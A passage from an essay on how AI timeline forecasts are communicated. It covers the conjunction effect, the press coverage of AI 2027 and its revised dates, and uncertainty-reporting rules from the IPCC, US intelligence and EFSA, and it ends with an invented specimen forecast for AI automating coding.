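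This seems to conflict with the finding that people don't mind ranges. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers may not take doubt as incompetence when a numerical range states it exactly. If so, a published distribution can make a forecast look more rigorous even while showing how uncertain it is. That supports titotal's complaint about the AI 2027 model, whose ranges were wide.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision may count as a sign of expertise unless people think it unwarranted. Readers who know the subject are better placed to notice unwarranted precision, and other readers may be the most easily influenced. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others’ confidence in social information use*, had 203 and then 213 Americans make a judgement, see other people's judgements and confidence, and revise their own judgement.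 Other people's confidence influenced participants most when they had little confidence themselves. Few readers have firm views about when AI will automate research, so a confidently stated date can probably sway them easily.

### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

Two things happening together can never be more probable than one of them alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment on 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would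 invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

Analysts found it hard to picture a break in relations without a reason, and the invasion gave them one. Scenarios work in the same way, since each step explains the next. But each step could also fail to happen. If every detail in a story has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the full story comes true is 33% with five details, 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. AI 2027 tells a long story, month by month, so its exact course was always very unlikely.

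Readers would also be wrong to reject a forecast because its story is improbable. An automated coder could arrive by the end of 2027 in thousands of ways, and the probability that it does is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Suppose that sum is 20%, and the story's particular path accounts for one in fifty of those cases. The story then has a 0.4% chance of happening, but if it gets some detail wrong, the 20% may hardly change. The date is therefore not refuted when a critic refutes one episode, nor is it any more likely because readers find the episodes gripping.

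Stories can also correct an oversight. The analysts who gave 0.14% may have estimated too low because no cause had occurred to them. After reading the other version, they could reasonably have raised their estimate of a break in relations to at least 0.47%. Similarly, someone who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research could reasonably move her forecast dates earlier after reading AI 2027. It is hard to tell such a justified revision from one caused by the story's vividness.

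In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tested whether imagining an outcome in detail makes it seem more likely. He had specialists think through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Each outcome then seemed more likely to them, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. A reader of the OECD's four outcomes for 2030 could make the same mistake, and would notice only if she wrote down her probabilities and added them up.

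Some psychologists think the conjunction effect is weaker evidence about how people reason than Tversky and Kahneman claimed. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "makes a good story", and a detailed account can be more plausible than a bare one. Tversky and Kahneman found that the error became much rarer when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. Readers might therefore judge an AI scenario better if asked in how many of 100 possible futures it would happen, rather than how likely it is. But even if the effect comes from how people interpret "probable", a reader who takes a scenario's plausibility for its probability will still be misled.

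### How AI 2027 reached the public

AI 2027 took its title from the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later. The title in effect reduced a much wider range of beliefs to a point forecast. In late 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. He added, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published."

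Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, objected on X that AI 2027's authors had moved their forecast to 2030 within months. He said the project should rebrand or announce the change in something bigger than a footnote. The authors then added a note to the scenario's foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Days after the new AI Futures Model appeared at the end of December, newspapers reported it as a postponement. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* described a "doom timeline" about three years late, with superintelligence now due in 2034. Calling the change a delay suggests that the event had a scheduled date, although the Independent article explained that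 2027 had been the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo on his earlier, longer timelines.

一色 (Isshiki), an editor at the Japanese technology site @IT, put the delay at about four years. Other comparisons give other answers.

| Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, the scenario's most likely year | Around 2030, Kokotajlo's date on X | 3 years |
| 2027, the scenario's most likely year | May 2031, the new model's central date for an automated coder | 4 years |
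| January 2027, the old model with Lifland's median inputs | December 2031, the new model with his median inputs | 5 years |
| 2030, Lifland's own median in April 2025 | 2032, his own median in the winter | 2 years |

Only the last row compares one person's median with his later median, and it shows the smallest change. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project complained that reporters had implied its forecasters were once confident of 2027, and had compared an old most likely year with a new median. The forecasters accepted part of the blame because they had not given much prominence to their old medians or their new most likely year.

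The reports also failed to convey the reasons for the change. Isshiki attributed the new dates to physical limits such as power shortages, slow data-centre construction and scarce chips. In the forecasters' accounting, slower growth in computing power and staff explained only about one year of the model's five-year change. The Independent's headline also dropped a condition from a statement by Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who had said that AI could be the last technology people build if they don't work out how to make it safe.

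The detail did not persuade every reader. Isshiki accepted that AI might one day far surpass people but thought the original scenario was close to fortune-telling because it named a year. The Independent reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus compared it to a Netflix thriller. Both follow the field closely, and they reacted as people tend to when a forecast seems too precise.

Defenders of the scenario reply that no probability distribution would have attracted so many readers. titotal noted that the scenario had reached millions of people, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. Critics found it useful too. Barez disagreed with its timeline but thought it had started important discussions, and Isshiki recommended the forecasts to readers to help them think about what they and their organisations would do.

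This is a good defence of writing a scenario, but a weaker one of the title. The authors had published both a story and distributions, and most of the misunderstanding came from the year in the title. The year may have helped the story spread, but nobody has tested whether it would have reached fewer people under a different title. Wintle and colleagues' results suggest that publishing the medians on a linked page was unlikely to correct the misunderstanding.

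By August 2026, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder had returned to 2030, the year he had given for a superhuman coder when AI 2027 came out. A reader who followed only the headlines would have seen the forecast date for superintelligence move from 2027 to 2034.

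## What a well-reported AI forecast contains

Climate scientists, American intelligence analysts and European food safety experts also report uncertain judgements to people who have to act on them, and each group has written rules for doing so. AI forecasters could borrow from all three.

### Rules in three other fields

The climate panel, the IPCC, asks authors to rate a finding in two separate ways. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "confidence" as how sound a finding is, judged by the evidence and the extent of expert agreement, and "likelihood" as the probability of an outcome. Authors who give a likelihood without a confidence level imply that their confidence is high.

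American intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has one set of rules for the scientists who write its assessments and another for the staff who explain them to the public.

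| Subject | Climate panel | US intelligence | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Seven defined terms, or figures if the evidence allows | Seven defined bands, from 1–5% up to 95–99% | Figures first, with any words after them |
| Strength of evidence | A separate scale from very low to very high confidence | A separate confidence level, never in the same sentence as a likelihood | Part of the probability, with the main sources of doubt described |
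| Assumptions | State them, and rate confidence in those that the finding is sensitive to | State those on which the argument rests, and what follows if they are wrong | State any on which the conclusion depends |
| Doubt outside the analysis | Estimate the effect of structural uncertainty | Assess plausible alternative explanations | Allow for doubts about the model itself |

The American standard has two further rules that suit forecasts. Analysts should name the observations that would change their judgement and explain how a new judgement differs from the last one they published.

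EFSA has the strictest rules on numbers. A range must come with the probability that it contains the true value. Writers must not call a figure the "best estimate", and for informed readers they must say whether it is a mean, a median or the most likely value. They should also avoid "about" and "approximately", because readers disagree about how wide a range those words imply.

The climate panel and EFSA would treat a forecast of AI's arrival differently. In the climate panel's guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to give no probability when evidence is limited and experts disagree, and to report both problems instead. Most long-range AI forecasts have both. EFSA's scientists can give a probability that expresses their judgement, and should report that they cannot conclude only if they have no basis for one. EFSA's approach suits AI forecasters better because nobody can score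 a forecast without a probability. The climate panel's confidence ratings are still useful for a model's inputs, since some are measurements and others are guesses.

### Whether people follow the rules

The IPCC introduced its 2010 guidance partly because its three working groups had each treated uncertainty differently in the previous report. One group mostly used likelihood and another combined likelihood with confidence, according to *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (IPCC, 2010).

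Authors applied the guidance inconsistently. *Confident, likely, or both* examined three special reports published in 2018 and 2019 and included interviews with 14 people involved in two of them. Confidence ratings made up between 79% and 98% of the uncertainty terms in the summaries for policymakers. Some authors thought "very confident" and "very likely" meant much the same, while others insisted they were different. Several blamed lack of time, and some had added the uncertainty terms only after writing the text.

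The study also found that statements of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors explained that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. Leaving out such statements could mislead readers of AI forecasts, because the least certain assumptions often have the most influence on the predicted date.

American intelligence agencies have changed their position on expressing likelihoods as percentages. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA history. A 2007 intelligence estimate on Iraq left percentages out because precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend", as Issues in Science and Technology records. Directive 203 now attaches a percentage range to every likelihood term.

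The directive also requires each agency to review its own products against the standards and report on this every year. ODNI runs a wider review and sends its findings to Congress, but the directive does not require it to publish how many products comply. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the reviewers' rating scale is reliable or valid, and notes that the document describing it does not appear to be public.

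The National Intelligence University found that the criteria for setting confidence levels varied. Source quality counted most in all of them, but some also included the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Sentences that combined a confidence level with a likelihood confused senior officials.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) states that every assessment must identify its sources of uncertainty and their effect on the conclusion. But the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) expected many conclusions to include no statement of uncertainty, because some assessments follow a standard procedure that already allows for the usual uncertainties, and in others the law requires a plain verdict such as "safe" or "not safe".

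Two EFSA reports show how scientists have applied the rules. The *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a sheep and goat disease, uses probability ranges that its working group agreed on by discussion, and it states that they did not come from precise calculations. For *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a report on chickens, experts judged each conclusion individually, then agreed on one of three ranges (50–100%, 66–100% or 90–100%). An expert who is 95% sure could choose any of these ranges, which makes them easy to agree on but hard to score.

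These examples don't show how often EFSA's scientists follow the rules, but EFSA reported good results from a trial of them. In *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’*, EFSA's head of risk assessment said officials found explicit uncertainty analysis helpful in plant health, where scientists already used it.

### A specimen forecast

All the figures in this example are invented. The short version is a bare median year:

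> AI will take over coding at a leading AI company in 2031.

Unlike the full version, this doesn't show the reader what "take over" means, how sure the forecaster is, or what would change her mind.

| Item | Forecast dated 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Event | METR reports that AI completed at least 90% of 500 coding tasks, drawn at random from the work of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with no human help between assignment and review. Cheating counts as failure. If METR stops publishing, the UK AI Security Institute's figure decides. |
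| Median and 80% range | October 2031, with a range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2042 |
| Most likely year | 2030, with a 17% chance; the accompanying story takes place in this year |
| Conditions | No government or company deliberately slows AI development, and no war cuts off the supply of chips. Otherwise the forecast is void. |
| Main model | January 2031, with an 80% range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2033 |
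| Different model | August 2029 |
| Judgement added afterwards | The median moves nine months later and the end of the range nine years later, to allow for shortages of data and for mistakes in the model |
| Indicators for the end of 2027 | 25% chance that AI completes half of the sampled tasks; 50% chance that its time horizon reaches 32 hours |
| Revisions | July 2026: median July 2032. January 2027: median October 2031, because new data shortened the doubling time. Event and adjustment unchanged. |

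The main model extrapolates the growth in AI's time horizon, as in the earlier worked example. The horizon is now eight hours and doubles every six months, and the forecaster guesses that AI needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That takes eight doublings, or 48 months. The forecast should also include a second table showing the assumptions that change this date most.

| Assumption | Central value | Alternative | Change in date | Basis |
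|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6 months | 4 months | 16 months earlier | Two years of measurements |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months later | Two years of measurements |
| Horizon needed | 1 work-year | 1 work-month | 22 months earlier | Guess |
| Horizon needed | 1 work-year | 12 work-years | 22 months later | Guess |
| Growth | Steady | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 14 months earlier | Disputed |

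The forecaster should also report the effect of at least one combined change. With a four-month doubling time and a required horizon of one work-month, the date moves 30 months earlier, not the 38 months found by adding the two rows. The last column follows the climate panel's advice to rate confidence in influential assumptions. It shows that better measurements could settle the doubling time before they settle the required horizon.

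The other model extrapolates the share of real tasks that AI completes, without using task length. If that share is 20% today, the odds of success are one to four, and a 90% share means odds of nine to one. The odds have to grow 36-fold, which takes 5.2 doublings. If they double every six months, the share reaches 90% in 31 months. Both models seem reasonable, so the 17-month gap between their dates is a rough minimum for the structural uncertainty.

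The indicators help to choose between the models. The second model implies that AI will complete half of the sampled tasks by the end of 2027, and the forecaster thinks this has only a 25% chance. She gives the event a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2030. She would raise this to 64% if AI reaches that level by the end of 2027 and lower it to 32% if not. If she publishes these figures in advance, readers can check whether she revises her forecast as promised.

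Readers can trace the revision in the log. In July 2026, nine doublings remained and each took seven months, so the main model gave October 2031. It now gives January 2031, nine months earlier, and the published median has moved by the same amount. The log records dates to the month because rounding to years could hide or exaggerate such a change.

### What supports each item

The evidence for these items varies a great deal, and four rest on argument alone.

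| Item | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Event that can resolve | Researchers gave different forecasts when AI Impacts randomly varied the wording of its questions | Experiment |
| Median with an 80% range | Numerical ranges cost little or no trust in the studies by van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues | Experiment |
| Most likely year | Newspapers compared the most likely year in AI 2027 with a later median and reported too long a delay | One case |
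| Conditions | Without them, nobody can tell whether a slowdown voids the forecast or refutes it | **Argument alone** |
| Influential assumptions | Kokotajlo's published sensitivity to the doubling time would have let outsiders anticipate part of his April 2026 revision | One case |
| Different model | Several growth curves fit METR's data about equally well but give dates years apart | Reanalysis of data |
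| Judgement added afterwards | People who run the model's code cannot otherwise recover the forecaster's actual view | **Argument alone** |
| Indicators with probabilities | Forecasters who had to answer for their results became more accurate | Experiment |
| Log of revisions | Readers can separate new evidence from a changed model or definition | **Argument alone** |
| Combining all the items | Each covers a gap that the others leave | **Argument alone** |

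Even the experiments support the items only indirectly, and none shows whether a reader would make a better decision with the full specimen than with the year alone.

Rules in other fields support some of the items that rest on argument. In *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, EFSA asks for the quantified result and a clear description of what the analysis could not quantify. This is the reason for showing the model's date and the judgement separately. The American rule on explaining changed judgements is a precedent for the log. Precedents are weaker evidence than results, though, because the climate panel's experience shows that a sensible rule can produce confusing reports.

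### Length, effort and readers who stop early

The full forecast replaces one short sentence with two tables and several hundred words. It also takes much more work, because the forecaster has to build a second model, choose indicators, and keep the log up to date. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, so she might have to revise the forecast every few months. Her definition depends on METR getting access to companies' internal work, which the companies may refuse.

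Forecasters could save effort by writing the full version only for forecasts that people are likely to act on. EFSA similarly prepares press releases, videos or other explanations for about a tenth of the more than 500 assessments and reports it publishes each year. But it is hard to know in advance which forecasts will spread.

Most readers will still see only the headline or the first few lines, and few will click for more, as Wintle and colleagues found. EFSA therefore puts the main message and its uncertainty first, with details further down, and tells staff that a headline must not suggest more certainty than the assessment does. For the specimen, a safer headline than "AI to take over coding in 2031" would be "80% chance that AI takes over coding at a leading AI company between 2029 and 2042". Some newspapers would replace it with something more striking, but readers who remember only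 this headline will remember a range.

A short summary can keep most of what matters:

> If no one deliberately slows development, there is an even chance that AI will complete 90% of coding tasks at a leading AI company without help by late 2031, and an 80% chance that this will happen between 2029 and 2042. Plausible changes to the assumed pace of progress, or to how capable AI must become, each move the even-chance date by up to two years, and a different kind of model puts it in 2029. If AI completes half of those tasks by the end of 2027, which has a 25% chance, the even-chance date will probably move earlier.

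The summary leaves out the log, the size of the judgemental adjustment, and the most likely year, which matters mainly to readers of the story. It keeps the weakest points, the assumptions, and the disagreement between models because the climate panel tended to drop statements like these. It gives "late 2031" instead of a month, following EFSA's rule against more precision than the assessment justifies.

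Before publishing, the forecaster can test the summary by asking a few people outside the field to paraphrase it, as Issues in Science and Technology recommends. If most of them repeat only "2031", she should rewrite the first sentence.
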